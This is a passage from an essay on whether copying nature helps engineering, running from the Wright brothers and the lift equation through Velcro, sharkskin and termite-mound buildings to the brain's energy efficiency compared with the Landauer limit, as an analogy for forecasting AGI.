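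Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, copied birds more closely. He measured the lift of curved wings during the 1880s, wrote a book called *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*, and made about two thousand glides between 1891 and 1896. He balanced by swinging his body to move the centre of gravity, which was a slow way to correct a glider and would have worked even less well on a larger machine. In August 1896 a gust pushed up the nose of his glider, which stalled and fell about fifty feet, and he died the next day. Lilienthal had also experimented with a small engine to flap his wing tips. The curved wing he took from birds was a great success, but his attempt to copy their propulsion failed.

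### What the Wrights took from birds

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, began to study flight seriously in 1899. They concluded that other people had nearly solved the problems of wings and engines, and that the main obstacle was balance. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), a speech to engineers in Chicago, Wilbur calculated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, which he said would be too little practice to ride a bicycle safely through a crowded street.

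Birds gave the Wright brothers confidence that people could fly. The Smithsonian's *The Flight Forebears* quotes a court deposition in which Wilbur said that insects, fish, reptiles, birds and mammals all flew despite their very different bodies, so it was reasonable to suppose that people might too. These animals were a better existence proof than AGI researchers have, because several kinds flew in different ways.

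The brothers gave conflicting accounts of whether birds also taught them how to control a machine. Wilbur told Chanute, an engineer who collected and published research on flight, that he had seen buzzards recover from gusts by twisting their wing tips, in a letter of May 1900, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (Wright, 1900). When the rear edge of one tip turns up and the other turns down, he wrote, the bird "becomes an animated windmill" and rolls. He planned to build a glider that used the same twist, which became known as wing warping.

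Orville denied this decades later, writing to J. Horace Lytle that he couldn't think of anything the brothers had first learned by watching birds. *The Critical Twist* (Callander, 1989) quotes him comparing learning to fly from birds with "learning the secret of magic from a magician". He meant that an observer notices the trick only after finding out what to look for.

In the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Experiments of 1899*, the historian Tom Crouch pieces together the events of that year from the Wright brothers' testimony. By June they had the idea of setting the left and right wings at different angles to the wind, so that one side would lift more than the other. Orville suggested turning the wings with gears, but Wilbur thought this would be too heavy. In July, while handling a small cardboard box in the bicycle shop, Wilbur noticed that he could twist it so that one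 end tilted up and the other down. He imagined the top and bottom of the box as the two wings of a biplane. Within days he was building a kite with a five-foot span that worked this way, and he flew it around the end of the month.

Wilbur's letter about buzzards came ten months after the box, so it can't show whether the bird or the idea came first. Wilbur may have seen the twist in the bird and then looked for a way to reproduce it, or he may have recognised it in the bird afterwards, as Orville said. The letter is still better evidence than Orville's account, and it suggests that birds played some part. Wilbur had experimented with the box himself, and he wrote the letter soon after the events and years before the brothers' patent lawsuits, whereas Orville gave his account long afterwards. The idea may instead have come from a book. Wilbur had read Étienne-Jules Marey, a French physiologist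 who described how birds move their wings, and Callander notes that the pamphlets the Smithsonian sent contained similar descriptions.

Other inventors had thought of twisting wings too. Chanute pointed this out during the lawsuits, and his friendship with the brothers suffered badly. In *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* he still gave them "immense credit" for the apparatus that made the idea work.

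Birds probably helped Wilbur to see that a flying machine could be steadied by changing the angles of its wings, but there is no sign that they suggested the mechanism. In Marr's terms, the brothers took at most a procedure from the buzzard and invented their own machinery to carry it out. They also added parts that no bird has. The 1900 glider had an elevator, the surface that tips the nose up or down, in front of the wings, and the 1902 glider had a movable vertical rudder connected to the wing-warping controls.

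The brothers had less success learning how birds soar. According to The Spectator (1948), Orville said they had watched circling buzzards for hours, month after month, but learned nothing until they could fly themselves and noticed the rising air. His remark about the magician fits this case.

### The lift equation and the wind tunnel

Designers of the time used an older form of the lift formula, *L* = *k* × *V*² × *S* × *C*, where *V* and *S* are again the wing's speed and area. The product *k* × *V*² × *S* is the force of the wind on a flat plate of that area held at right angles to it, and *C* is the wing's lift as a fraction of that force. The constant *k* combines the density of the air with how strongly a flat plate resists it.

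The 1903 Wright Flyer had 510 square feet of wing, an airspeed of about 30 miles per hour and a *C* of about 0.5. In pounds, feet and miles per hour, *k* is 0.0033, so the lift was 0.0033 × 900 × 510 × 0.5, or about 750 pounds. Orville Wright, in *How We Made The First Flight*, put the weight of the machine and its pilot at 750 to 800 pounds, so the Flyer had hardly any lift to spare.

Most earlier designers had used a *k* of about 0.005, a value associated with the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton. With that figure, the Flyer's calculated lift would have been nearly 1,150 pounds. A designer who wanted to lift 750 pounds at the same speed would have thought 333 square feet of wing was enough, but those wings would have lifted only about 495 pounds. Cayley's measurements in 1809 had implied a more accurate *k* of about 0.0039, but the higher figure remained in use for most of the century.

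When the Wrights tested their 1900 glider at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, it produced less lift than they had calculated. It should have carried a man in a 21-mile-an-hour wind with its wings tilted up by three degrees, but it needed about 25 miles an hour and nearly twenty degrees. Wilbur suspected that the wings were too flat, that the cloth leaked air or that Lilienthal's tables were wrong. For 1901 the brothers made the wings more curved and increased their area from 165 to 308 square feet, but the lift was still far below what they had calculated.

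That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a box six feet long with a fan at one end, and tested about two hundred small wings in it. They mounted each wing on a balance so that its lift pulled against the push of the same wind on small flat plates. This let them find *C* without knowing *k* or the exact wind speed. They worked out *k* separately from the forces on their gliders. Lilienthal's values of *C* were fairly good for wings shaped like his, so much of the trouble came from *k* and from applying his figures to stubbier wings. In a 1919 letter transcribed by the Shapell Manuscript Foundation, Orville still called the old tables "entirely unreliable" and said this laboratory work had made the powered machine possible.

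The same equation works for Cayley's rook. Each square foot of its wing held up a pound at 34.5 feet per second, or 23.5 miles an hour, which gives a *C* of about 0.55, close to the Flyer's. The equation covers both feathered and cloth wings, as Hayes and Ford would expect.

However, the Wrights couldn't have explained why a wing has a particular value of *C*. The modern explanation is circulation theory. Air moves faster over the top of a wing than underneath, as if a flow circulating around the wing were added to the steady wind. The lift on each metre of wing is *ρV*Γ, where Γ is the strength of that circulation. Martin Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Zhukovsky in Russia worked this out between 1902 and 1906, and Ludwig Prandtl and his colleagues later extended it to wings of finite length. The Wrights didn't use this theory. They knew that lift grows with the square of the speed, but otherwise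 relied mostly on measurements and a sensible division of the problem.

The brothers could also apply those measurements to things that no animal has, such as a propeller. They had planned to adapt the theory of ships' propellers, but the library books contained only rules of thumb. After a couple of months of argument, they worked out how to treat a propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral and calculated its thrust from their wind-tunnel data. This is Hayes and Ford's best evidence, because nobody could have designed a propeller by copying a bird. But the brothers' knowledge was closer to AI's scaling laws than to a full theory, because they could predict how a design would perform without knowing why.

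### Did engines decide the date?

Kokotajlo's assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for the power and weight of engines from before and around the time of the first flights. Kokotajlo plotted them and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines began to match bird muscle in power for their weight. He concluded that the decade of the first flight depended on progress in engines, and that insight and experiment determined who achieved it. He admits that Nanjajjar couldn't find figures for many engines, that many of the steam figures include the weight of a whole locomotive, and that the figure for muscle comes from one species of bird.

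Cayley had made much the same claim in 1809, when he wrote that flight needed only an engine that gave more power for its weight than animal muscle. He thought a one-horsepower steam engine with an hour's fuel and water might weigh as little as 163 pounds, and he expected people to be travelling by air "soon". He identified the right variable but was wrong about the date by most of a century, because he was too optimistic about engines. Forecasters who compare computers with brains could make the same mistake, although they have better records of how fast chips improve than he had for engines.

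When Chanute introduced Wilbur's 1901 speech, he said that the lightest steam engines of fifteen years earlier had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. By 1901 there were steam engines at 10 pounds per horsepower and petrol engines at 12½ to 15. The Flyer used about 12 horsepower. At 60 pounds per horsepower, its engine would have weighed 720 pounds, almost as much as the whole aircraft with its pilot. So even the Wrights' design couldn't have flown with an engine from the mid-1880s, which strongly supports Kokotajlo's view.

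But a light engine was not enough. In 1890 Clément Ader's steam-powered *Éole* rose about a foot and travelled perhaps 165 feet, but it had no tail and no way to control roll. His *Avion III* of 1897 never left the ground. Hiram Maxim built a four-ton biplane with 360 horsepower, which rose a few inches above its track in 1894 and crashed.

In 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew a 30-pound steam model for more than half a mile, and he assumed that he could scale it up to carry a pilot. But doubling every dimension multiplies the weight by eight and the wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing must carry twice as much. Langley gave the full-sized machine a 52-horsepower engine, more than four times as powerful as the Wrights', but neglected the machine's structure and control. It crashed into the Potomac River twice in late 1903, the second time nine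 days before the Wrights flew.

These failures complicate Kokotajlo's conclusion without refuting it. Ader's hop suggests that engines were already nearly good enough in 1890, but the first controlled flight came thirteen years later. Engines determined the earliest possible date for flight, and problems of control and structure caused most of the delay after that.

How much power an inventor needed also depended on what the inventor knew. Maxim's machine weighed about 22 pounds per horsepower. The Flyer weighed more than 60, so its good wings and propellers let the Wrights fly with roughly a third of Maxim's power per pound. The power of bird muscle was therefore a rough guide to when flight would become practical, and there was no special threshold where engines matched it. Still, engines were improving so quickly that worse aerodynamics might have delayed flight by only a few years. Kokotajlo's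 claim holds up reasonably well if "decade" means within ten or fifteen years.

### How birds and aircraft compare

The Wrights also used birds to judge how efficient a flying machine could be. In an undated letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur guessed that a machine could carry at most about 75 pounds per horsepower at thirty miles an hour, and said the brothers would revise their views if someone proved that birds did much better. In another letter to Chanute (Wright, 1905), he reported measuring a crow and said he was "far from believing" that it used less power for its weight and speed.

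AI Impacts, a research group that compares evolution with human engineering to forecast AI, made a broader comparison in *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020). Its first measure is the mass a flier moves times the distance, divided by the energy used. The second is distance divided by energy.

| Flier | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
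|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

On the first measure, the Flyer was about fifty times less efficient than an albatross. It still mattered more to anyone who wanted to travel, and its successors improved quickly. On the second measure, the butterfly is easily the most efficient, mostly because it weighs about half a gram. AI Impacts describes the underlying figures as "very rough" in *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020).

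The Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone, seems to beat the albatross by a factor of fifty, but AI Impacts didn't count the sunlight the drone collects. Before AI Impacts added the Zephyr to the comparison, the albatross was two to eight times better than the best machine, the Boeing 747.

Basic mechanics explains why the 747 and the animals are so close. In level flight, lift equals weight, *mg*, and drag equals weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio, *L*/*D*. If a flier turns a fraction *η* of its energy into useful work against drag, its mass times the distance it travels per joule is *η*(*L*/*D*)/*g*. Neither size nor material appears in the formula. For a jet that turns a third of its fuel energy into useful work and has a lift-to-drag ratio of 17, the result is 0.58 kg·m/J, in the middle of AI Impacts' range for the 747. Life Itself's *Planes II* asks whether physics sets one energy cost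 per ton and kilometre for a 100-gram tern and a 300-ton 747. The formula suggests that it comes close, provided that their muscles and engines are about equally efficient and their lift-to-drag ratios are similar.

By the same formula, an albatross with muscles that are 25 percent efficient and a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 should score only about 0.5. Its actual score is several times higher because it takes energy from the wind. Its lead therefore comes more from using the wind than from better wings or muscles. Consistent with this, Orville wrote in 1919 that the buzzards he had observed had a gliding angle no better than an aeroplane's.

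Aircraft far exceed birds in speed and payload. A 747 cruises at about 250 metres a second, while the albatrosses in AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (2020) averaged 12 metres a second over the ground. The heaviest true flying bird, the great bustard, rarely weighs more than 42 pounds, according to The Marginalian (2024), while an airliner can carry hundreds of people.

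Birds are still better than aeroplanes at other tasks. In the satire *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs*, Guzey judges aircraft by how well they do the work of cuckoo chicks and hummingbirds, and they fail badly. The satire works because no single score covers everything a flier does. Comparing an AI system with a person is difficult for the same reason, and someone can make either look superior by choosing which tasks to compare.

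### Why small fliers flap

Flapping works best for small fliers. If two birds have the same shape and one is twice as long, the larger must fly about 1.4 times as fast to stay up, because each square foot of its wing carries twice the load. So it needs more power per pound. But its wings must beat more slowly, and muscles that contract less often produce less power per pound. Above a certain size, a bird can't flap hard enough to fly. An engine avoids this limit because its power doesn't depend on how quickly a wing can beat.

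Air also behaves differently around wings of different sizes. Engineers track the change with the Reynolds number, which for a wing is based on the distance from front edge to back. This number is in the tens of millions for an airliner's wing and around a hundred for a fruit fly's. At a fly's scale, air behaves more like syrup, and the smooth wing sections that suit aircraft produce much less lift for their drag.

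An insect overcomes this by sweeping its wings through the air at a steep angle. A small whirlpool of air forms behind the front edge and lowers the pressure above the wing, which adds lift. On a wing moving straight ahead, the whirlpool would soon break away, but the insect reverses its stroke before that happens and makes a new one. Its wings can also move fast while its body stays still, so it can hover. They are so light that beating them hundreds of times a second takes relatively little energy.

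Engineers building insect-sized aircraft have copied insects. Harvard's RoboBee, which weighs less than a tenth of a gram, flies with two flapping wings. At the size of a hummingbird, the choice is less clear because small rotors also work well. Success with aeroplanes did not quickly lead to an explanation of flapping. The National Wildlife Federation's *The Mystery of Flight* reported in the 1990s that exactly what an animal does when it flies had remained "elusive", and Kokotajlo found a more recent source that still listed a full theory of flapping as an unsolved problem.

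### From flight to intelligence

The insects show that the best design depends on size, a point Hayes and Ford left out of the argument for principles. The same physical laws apply to flies, albatrosses and airliners, but different designs work best at different sizes. Even if researchers found general laws of intelligence, the best design for a brain might differ from the best design for a data centre, which is a further reason to doubt Cannell's claim that efficient AGI must resemble a brain.

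Some features of animals also reflect limits on evolution that engineers don't share. No bird has a propeller, partly because blood vessels and nerves can't easily cross a joint that spins freely. The brain's slow signals may reflect a similar limit.

Intelligence may be harder than flight to divide into separate problems, which weakens the comparison. Cayley could separate lift, thrust and control because a different part of the machine could provide each, and the Wrights could test a wing in a wind tunnel and use the result in an aircraft. Planning, memory and learning depend heavily on one another, and researchers have no agreed measure of any of them that predicts how well a finished system will do a job. AI developers test small models before building large ones, but such tests can mislead when something important changes with size, as Langley's crashes show.

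The aeroplane also had a pilot. Wilbur told Chanute in 1900 that flight chiefly needed "skill rather than machinery", and that people could more reasonably hope to equal birds in knowledge than to match nature's machinery. The Wrights made the Flyer unstable and relied on the pilot to correct it constantly. In the following decade Lawrence Sperry built an automatic pilot from gyroscopes, without copying a bird's brain, but it could only hold an aircraft steady. People still had to decide where to go and what to do when something went wrong. The Wrights could leave those decisions to a human brain, so their success is poor evidence about how hard it is to build a machine that makes them itself.

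## What copying organisms has achieved in other engineering

Engineers have copied designs and working principles from burrs, geckos, sharks, whales and termites, as well as birds. This practice is known as biomimicry or biomimetics. Natural selection works under restrictions that no engineer would accept, so designs copied from organisms are not necessarily excellent, although enthusiasts often say they must be because evolution has had so long to improve them.

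### How natural selection differs from an engineer

An engineer can discard a design and start again, but natural selection only favours some variants of existing animals over others, so each species inherits its ancestors' parts with small changes. This can produce poor designs, such as the route of the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which carries signals from the brain to most of the muscles of the voice box. On the left side, the nerve runs down into the chest, loops under the main artery from the heart and returns to the throat. In a giraffe this detour adds several metres, although the voice box is close to the brain. In fish, the equivalent nerve runs fairly directly to the gills, passing behind an artery. As the descendants of fish evolved necks, the heart moved down into the chest and the nerve lengthened with it. Each extra millimetre did almost no harm, whereas a shorter route would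 have required a large change in how the embryo develops.

Every intermediate form also has to survive and breed. A species can't go through a thousand generations of bad eyesight on the way to a better eye, though a company can lose money for years while it develops a better product. Evolution also can't transfer features between distant species, so bats can't acquire feathers from birds, whereas the Wrights could put a petrol engine on a machine derived from a box kite.

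An animal's body must grow at body temperature from whatever the animal eats, whereas steelmaking needs a furnace at about 1,500 °C. The biologist Steven Vogel observed in his sceptical survey *Cats' Paws and Catapults* (1998) that no known organism contains a metal part, although every cell can handle metal atoms.

Finally, selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. A peacock's tail makes him easier to catch, but it persists because peahens prefer it. An engineer who modelled an aircraft on a peacock would have to recognise that the tail is for courtship. Kokotajlo's explanation of why evolved brains look so complex relies on the same differences. An organism is therefore good evidence that a design works in that organism's circumstances, but much weaker evidence that no better design exists.

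### Burrs, geckos, sharks and whales

Velcro is the best-known success. In 1941 George de Mestral, a Swiss engineer, looked through a microscope at burrs stuck to his clothes and his dog. Their spines ended in tiny hooks, which caught in loops of cloth or fur. He spent years learning to make a strip of nylon hooks and a matching strip of nylon loops. De Mestral copied the mechanism at roughly its original size and ignored the rest of the plant. He also had to improve on it, because a burr needs to catch only once, while a fastener must open and close thousands of times. Velcro is quicker to fasten than buttons or laces, but it is noisy and collects fluff, so it replaced them only for some uses.

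Na and Kim (2025), in *Trends in National R&D Projects on Biomimetics in South Korea*, call this sort of invention "biology push" because it starts with a discovery about an organism. In "technology pull", engineers start with a problem and search for an organism that has solved it. Their example of technology pull is the Japanese bullet train, whose designers studied the kingfisher's head and beak to reduce noise.

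Adhesives modelled on gecko feet have been harder to develop. A gecko's foot has about half a million hairs, and each splits into hundreds of flat tips roughly 200 nanometres wide. The tips get so close to a wall that van der Waals forces, the weak attractions between neighbouring molecules, add up to a strong grip. The hairs hold when the gecko drags its foot along the surface and let go when it changes their angle. In 2003 physicists at the University of Manchester made a tape with similar plastic hairs, but it lost its grip after a few uses.

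A team at the University of Massachusetts Amherst did better in 2012 by leaving out the hairs. They found that the greatest force an adhesive pad can hold grows as √(*A*/*C*), where *A* is the area of contact and *C* is how far the pad stretches under a given load. A good pad must be soft enough to touch the wall everywhere but hard to stretch along it. The team copied the gecko's combination of soft skin and stiff tendons by joining a soft pad to stiff fabric. A pad the size of an index card held about 700 pounds on glass. Gecko-inspired grippers now help robots lift smooth, flat objects, and they work in a vacuum, where suction cups can't. On rough or dirty surfaces, ordinary glue is usually cheaper and better.

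There is a more exact theory of how sharkskin reduces friction. A fast shark's scales carry fine ridges along the direction of flow. Close to the skin, turbulent water forms small swirls that bring fast-moving water down to the surface and increase friction. Ridges at the right spacing keep most of these swirls out of the valleys between the ridges. The best spacing is about 15*ν*/*u*, where *ν* is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density and *u* is a speed that measures how hard the fluid rubs on the surface. For an airliner at cruising height, *ν* is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second and *u* is around 8 metres per second, which gives a spacing of 0.075 millimetres. Ridges on sharks are a similar size.

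In laboratory tests, such ridges reduce friction by up to about 10 percent. Lufthansa Technik and the chemical company BASF developed a ridged film for the Boeing 777 that saves about 1 percent of its fuel, which is a worthwhile saving for an airline. The saving is much smaller than the laboratory figure because friction is only part of an aircraft's drag and the film covers only part of its surface.

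Sharkskin swimsuits are a less convincing example. In 2012 Johannes Oeffner and George Lauder of Harvard fixed real sharkskin and a "sharkskin" swimsuit fabric to a flapping robotic foil. The real skin made the foil swim about 12 percent faster than the same skin with its scales sanded down. The fabric, which looked like sharkskin but lacked the sharp, regular ridges, gave no consistent benefit. The suits behind the records of 2008 and 2009 worked mainly by squeezing the body and helping it to float, although Nautilus' *The Termite and the Architect* (2013) credits sharkskin textures with helping Olympic swimmers to break records.

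Humpback whales have bumps, called tubercles, along the front edges of their flippers. A wing stalls when it meets the flow at too steep an angle. The flow breaks away from its upper surface and most of the lift disappears. In wind-tunnel tests published in 2004, a model flipper with bumps could tilt about 40 percent further before stalling than a smooth one. The bumps create swirls that help keep the flow attached. In later tests on straight wings, the bumps often reduced lift before the stall and helped only after it. This suits a humpback, which turns sharply to catch fish, better than an airliner, whose pilots avoid stalling. Manufacturers have sold large ventilation fans with bumpy blades, but tubercles haven't become standard on aircraft or wind turbines. Aircraft designers have also long been able to delay a stall by fixing small vanes to a wing.

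### The Eastgate Centre and the wrong termite mound

In 1991 the investment group Old Mutual asked the Zimbabwean architect Mick Pearce to design a 55,000-square-metre office and shopping complex in Harare that needed no conventional air-conditioning. According to Nautilus, termite mounds inspired Pearce. He relied on a theory that the Swiss entomologist Martin Lüscher had made popular in 1961. Lüscher thought that heat from the termites and the fungus they farm made stale air rise through a central chimney and escape through the porous walls, drawing in fresh air from below.

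The finished building, the Eastgate Centre, stores heat in its own structure. IMechE's *Nature's engineers inspire sustainable building designs* describes how the walls and floors absorb heat during Harare's warm days and large fans flush it out on cool nights. Warm air leaves through 48 brick chimneys. Cooling a mass *m* by Δ*T* degrees removes heat *mc*Δ*T*, where *c* is about 880 joules per kilogram per degree for concrete. A cubic metre of concrete weighs roughly 2,400 kilograms, so cooling it by five degrees overnight lets it absorb about 10.6 million joules the next day. Over eight working hours that is about 370 watts, or the body heat of three or four office workers.

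The mounds turned out to work differently. *Bright Lights, Bug City* (Ball, 2010) explains that the American biologist J. Scott Turner and the British engineer Rupert Soar injected a tracer gas into mounds of two southern African species. Lüscher's theory implied that the gas would flow steadily from the nest to the outer walls, but it arrived slowly in small puffs. The walls were also usually warmer than the nest, which would have opposed the rising current Lüscher had imagined. Turner and Soar concluded that gusts of wind push the air back and forth, much as breathing does in a lung. Turner also found that nest temperatures followed those of the surrounding soil over the year, according to Harvard Gazette's *Termites as architects* (2010). In a 2008 paper, which Ouellette summarises in *No A/C?*, they argued that Pearce had worked from mistaken assumptions, since there was no solid evidence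 that termites regulate the temperature of their nests.

Biologists have since revised that account too. Karibi-Botoye, Theraulaz and colleagues (2025), in *Termite mound architecture and climate control*, report that the temperature in nests varies by at most about 4 °C in a day, while the air outside can vary by 20 °C. The soil's capacity to hold heat could explain much of this stability without any regulation by the termites. They say the most widely accepted explanation of the ventilation is now that the sun heats the outer channels by day, which makes air rise there. At night these channels become cooler than the nest and the current reverses. Turner and Soar helped write a paper on this mechanism, *Solar powered ventilation of African termite mounds* (2017). Lüscher may have been roughly right about some mounds, because Ball describes forest mounds in Côte d'Ivoire in which warm air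 rises through the nest and escapes at the top.

The building still works well, although estimates of its energy savings differ. Ouellette reports that it uses less than 10 percent of the energy of a conventional building its size, while Lafayette College reports a saving of 35 percent. Turner credits Pearce's skill as an architect. Pearce took a general idea from the termites and developed it with people who understood how heat moves through buildings, so a mistake about insects did little harm. AI researchers have no equivalent theory of intelligence that they could use to correct their mistakes about the brain.

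### Vogel's doubts and Vincent's 12 percent

Vogel's 2003 article *Nature's Swell, But Is It Worth Copying?* lists human inventions that have few or no counterparts in living things, including woven cloth, balloons, heat engines and wheels that turn on axles. It also examines the claim that spider silk is, ounce for ounce, five times as strong as steel. By Vogel's figures, a steel wire and a silk thread of equal thickness are equally strong, at about 2 gigapascals. Silk is stronger by weight because steel is roughly six times as dense. Kevlar, which is nearly as light as silk, is almost twice as strong as either.

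Silk is unusual in that it stretches a long way and returns only 35 percent of the energy that stretched it. This is ideal for a web, because a fly that hits it neither breaks the threads nor bounces off. In a review of Vogel's book, Zimmer (1998) explains that the same property would make silk a poor parachute cord, because silk heats up as it stretches. A thin thread loses the heat quickly, but a thick cord might snap.

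Vogel concluded that close imitation has had "no glorious history", but he thought organisms' designs were worth studying because they differ so much from ours. Many plants and animals are flexible where an engineer would make something stiff. A leaf in a storm, for example, curls up, which reduces the force of the wind on it. Vogel also suspected that a method used by both organisms and engineers may be the best one available. This supports Cannell's appeal to the similarities between artificial networks and the visual cortex, but only to the extent that engineers arrived at those similarities independently.

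In *Biomimetics* (2006), the biologist Julian Vincent, Bogatyreva and colleagues tried to measure how much biological and engineered designs have in common. They used TRIZ, a method of solving engineering problems that Soviet researchers had developed by studying patents. TRIZ describes a problem as a conflict between two properties. Strength conflicts with weight, for example, because making a beam stronger usually makes it heavier. A table with 39 properties along each side shows which of forty general principles inventors have used to resolve each conflict. One principle is to divide an object into parts, and another is to change its temperature.

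Vincent's team analysed living things in the same way, using about 500 biological phenomena covering 270 functions, according to *The Advanced BioTRIZ Method Based on LTE and MPV*. They sorted the conflicts into six broad fields (substance, structure, energy, information, space and time) and found that the principles biology and technology used for similar conflicts overlapped by only 12 percent. *Organismal Design and Biomimetics* adds that technology relied on energy about 60 percent of the time and biology about 5 percent. For example, an engineer who needs a tougher material might develop a new alloy and melt it in a furnace, whereas bone gets its toughness from the arrangement of a brittle mineral and a soft protein.

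The 12 percent figure measures the overlap between how biology and technology solve problems. It doesn't measure how often biomimicry succeeds, or show that biology has the better answer in the other 88 percent of cases. If the researchers had classified their examples differently, the figure could have been different. The low overlap supports both sides of the argument, since it suggests that organisms contain many ideas engineers haven't tried, but also that such ideas may not fit easily into the rest of an engineer's design. Training a larger network on more chips, with more electricity, fits the researchers' description of how technology solves problems.

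### How often biomimetic designs reach use

Na and Kim measured success more directly. They studied 5,202 biomimetic research projects that the South Korean government funded between 2009 and 2023 and found that 326, or about 6 percent, had led to commercial products. Most of those products were still new to the market, and only two had reached maturity. Much of the money went to basic university research, which seldom leads quickly to a product, and Na and Kim give no comparable figure for other kinds of research. Their search terms also brought in a good deal of medical work, such as growing tissue and delivering drugs, which has little to do with borrowing a design from another species.

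*Biomimicry in Architecture* found that few biomimetic buildings had yet been completed. EBRC (2026), an American engineering-biology consortium, blames a lack of funding to test products and scale them up. That may well be true, but it applies to most new technology, so it is little evidence for or against copying organisms.

Defenders of biomimicry also say that many failures come from copying an organism's form without its function. Soar told Nautilus that most biomimicry barely mimics biology. He thinks architects borrow shapes when they should borrow processes, such as the simple rules thousands of termites follow to build a mound without a plan. The swimsuits support his view, since the fabric copied the look of sharkskin but not what makes sharkskin work. The gecko pads that left out the hairs also support it, because they kept the relation between softness and stiffness.

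Researchers at Georgia Tech and Cornell modelled how a honeybee colony divides its foragers among patches of flowers without a leader. More than a decade later, engineers adapted the model to divide servers among websites, copying the colony's procedure but nothing about the bees' bodies. EBRC cites this as an example of basic biology that eventually proved useful.

The reply is persuasive about particular failures, but it can become an excuse if people use it for every failure. A tubercled wing reproduces the function correctly but may still be worse for an airliner. Engineers also can't copy a function until somebody has worked out what it is, and termite researchers still disagree after more than sixty years.

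### When copying works

Copying organisms has worked best when engineers understood the mechanism. De Mestral could see the hooks on the burrs, and designers can use theory to work out how far apart to put drag-reducing ridges like those on shark skin. Neuroscientists don't yet agree on how the brain learns, so an engineer who copies a brain circuit today may be relying on a mistaken explanation of how it works, like Lüscher's account of airflow in termite mounds.

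Cheap experiments can partly make up for not knowing what a biological structure does. Andréen and Soar (2023), in *Termite-inspired metamaterials for flow-active building envelopes*, made a nylon copy of a network of tunnels from a mound's outer wall, although biologists hadn't settled what the tunnels were for. They used a loudspeaker to move the air in the copy back and forth by about five millimetres. At around 40 cycles a second, this made carbon dioxide cross the network about five times as fast as it did without the speaker. The tunnels could therefore be useful in a building whatever they do for termites. AI researchers can likewise test an idea from neuroscience, often without building any hardware, and keep it if it helps.

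The success of a copy also depends on how closely it matches the organism in size and materials. The blog post *Against Biomimicry* summarises Vogel's argument that sea creatures are poor models for ships because they are much smaller. A hull moving along the surface makes waves, and going faster than about 1.34√*L* knots, where *L* is the hull's length at the waterline in feet, takes far more power. That speed is little more than a knot for a duck but nearly 27 knots for a 400-foot ship. Swimming underwater avoids the problem, which helps a small animal much more than a large ship. Similarly, the brain's ways of coping with slow cells and a small power supply are more likely to suit a small robot or a phone than a data centre.

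Even a well-understood design at the right scale is useful only if the engineer needs it to do what it did for the organism. A burr and a fastener both have to grip cloth, but an airliner never has to turn as tightly as a whale. The brain evolved to keep an animal alive and help it reproduce, while an AGI has to do intellectual work. But both must learn from experience and cope with unfamiliar situations, so the brain's methods of learning are more worth copying than its control of heartbeat and hunger.

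## How close the brain is to the physical limits on energy

Cannell's claim that efficient AGI must resemble the brain depends on the brain being close to the physical limits on computing. His critics point out that the brain uses millions of times more energy than thermodynamics requires. Simple arithmetic supports both descriptions of the brain's efficiency, because they refer to different limits.

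### The Landauer limit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the strict limit in 1961. A bit of memory holds either 0 or 1. To erase it, a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. A system with *W* equally likely states has an entropy of *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. Erasing the bit therefore lowers the memory's entropy by *k* ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Heat *Q* released at absolute temperature *T* adds *Q*/*T* to their entropy, so erasing a bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat.

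At body temperature, 310 degrees above absolute zero, this comes to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists often measure such small energies in electronvolts (eV). One eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the limit is a little under 0.02 eV. *Landauer's Principle* (2016) calls the result "somewhat disputed", but both sides of the argument about the brain accept it. The limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which never discards information and could run its steps backwards, might use less energy. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* traces the study of such machines to Charles Bennett's work in 1973.

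Cannell assumes that the brain runs on 10 watts, half the usual figure. If it performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, each one uses 10⁻¹³ joules, about 30 million times the Landauer limit.

Ma and Guo get a very different answer in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, which puts the brain at only 1.26 times the limit. The same calculation appears in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which estimates that the brain can perform up to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ high-precision operations a second and assumes that each erases 128 bits. The minimum power is then 2.37 watts, close to the roughly 3 watts that the brain spends on computing and communication. But this number of operations is a theoretical maximum, about six thousand times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ a second. With Carlsmith's figure, the same method gives a minimum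 of 0.4 milliwatts, and the brain's 3 watts is nearly eight thousand times that.

Other evidence also puts neurons far from the limit. The physicist David Wolpert expects them to be very inefficient by this standard because a neuron uses such complicated machinery to send one bit along its output fibre (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). *Brain activity and cognition* reports that measurements of blowflies' visual systems support the same conclusion.

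### Why Cannell still calls the brain efficient

Cannell thinks the Landauer limit is the wrong standard because no useful computer could run at it. In *Brain efficiency*, he adds to that limit the energy needed for reliability, precision and wiring.

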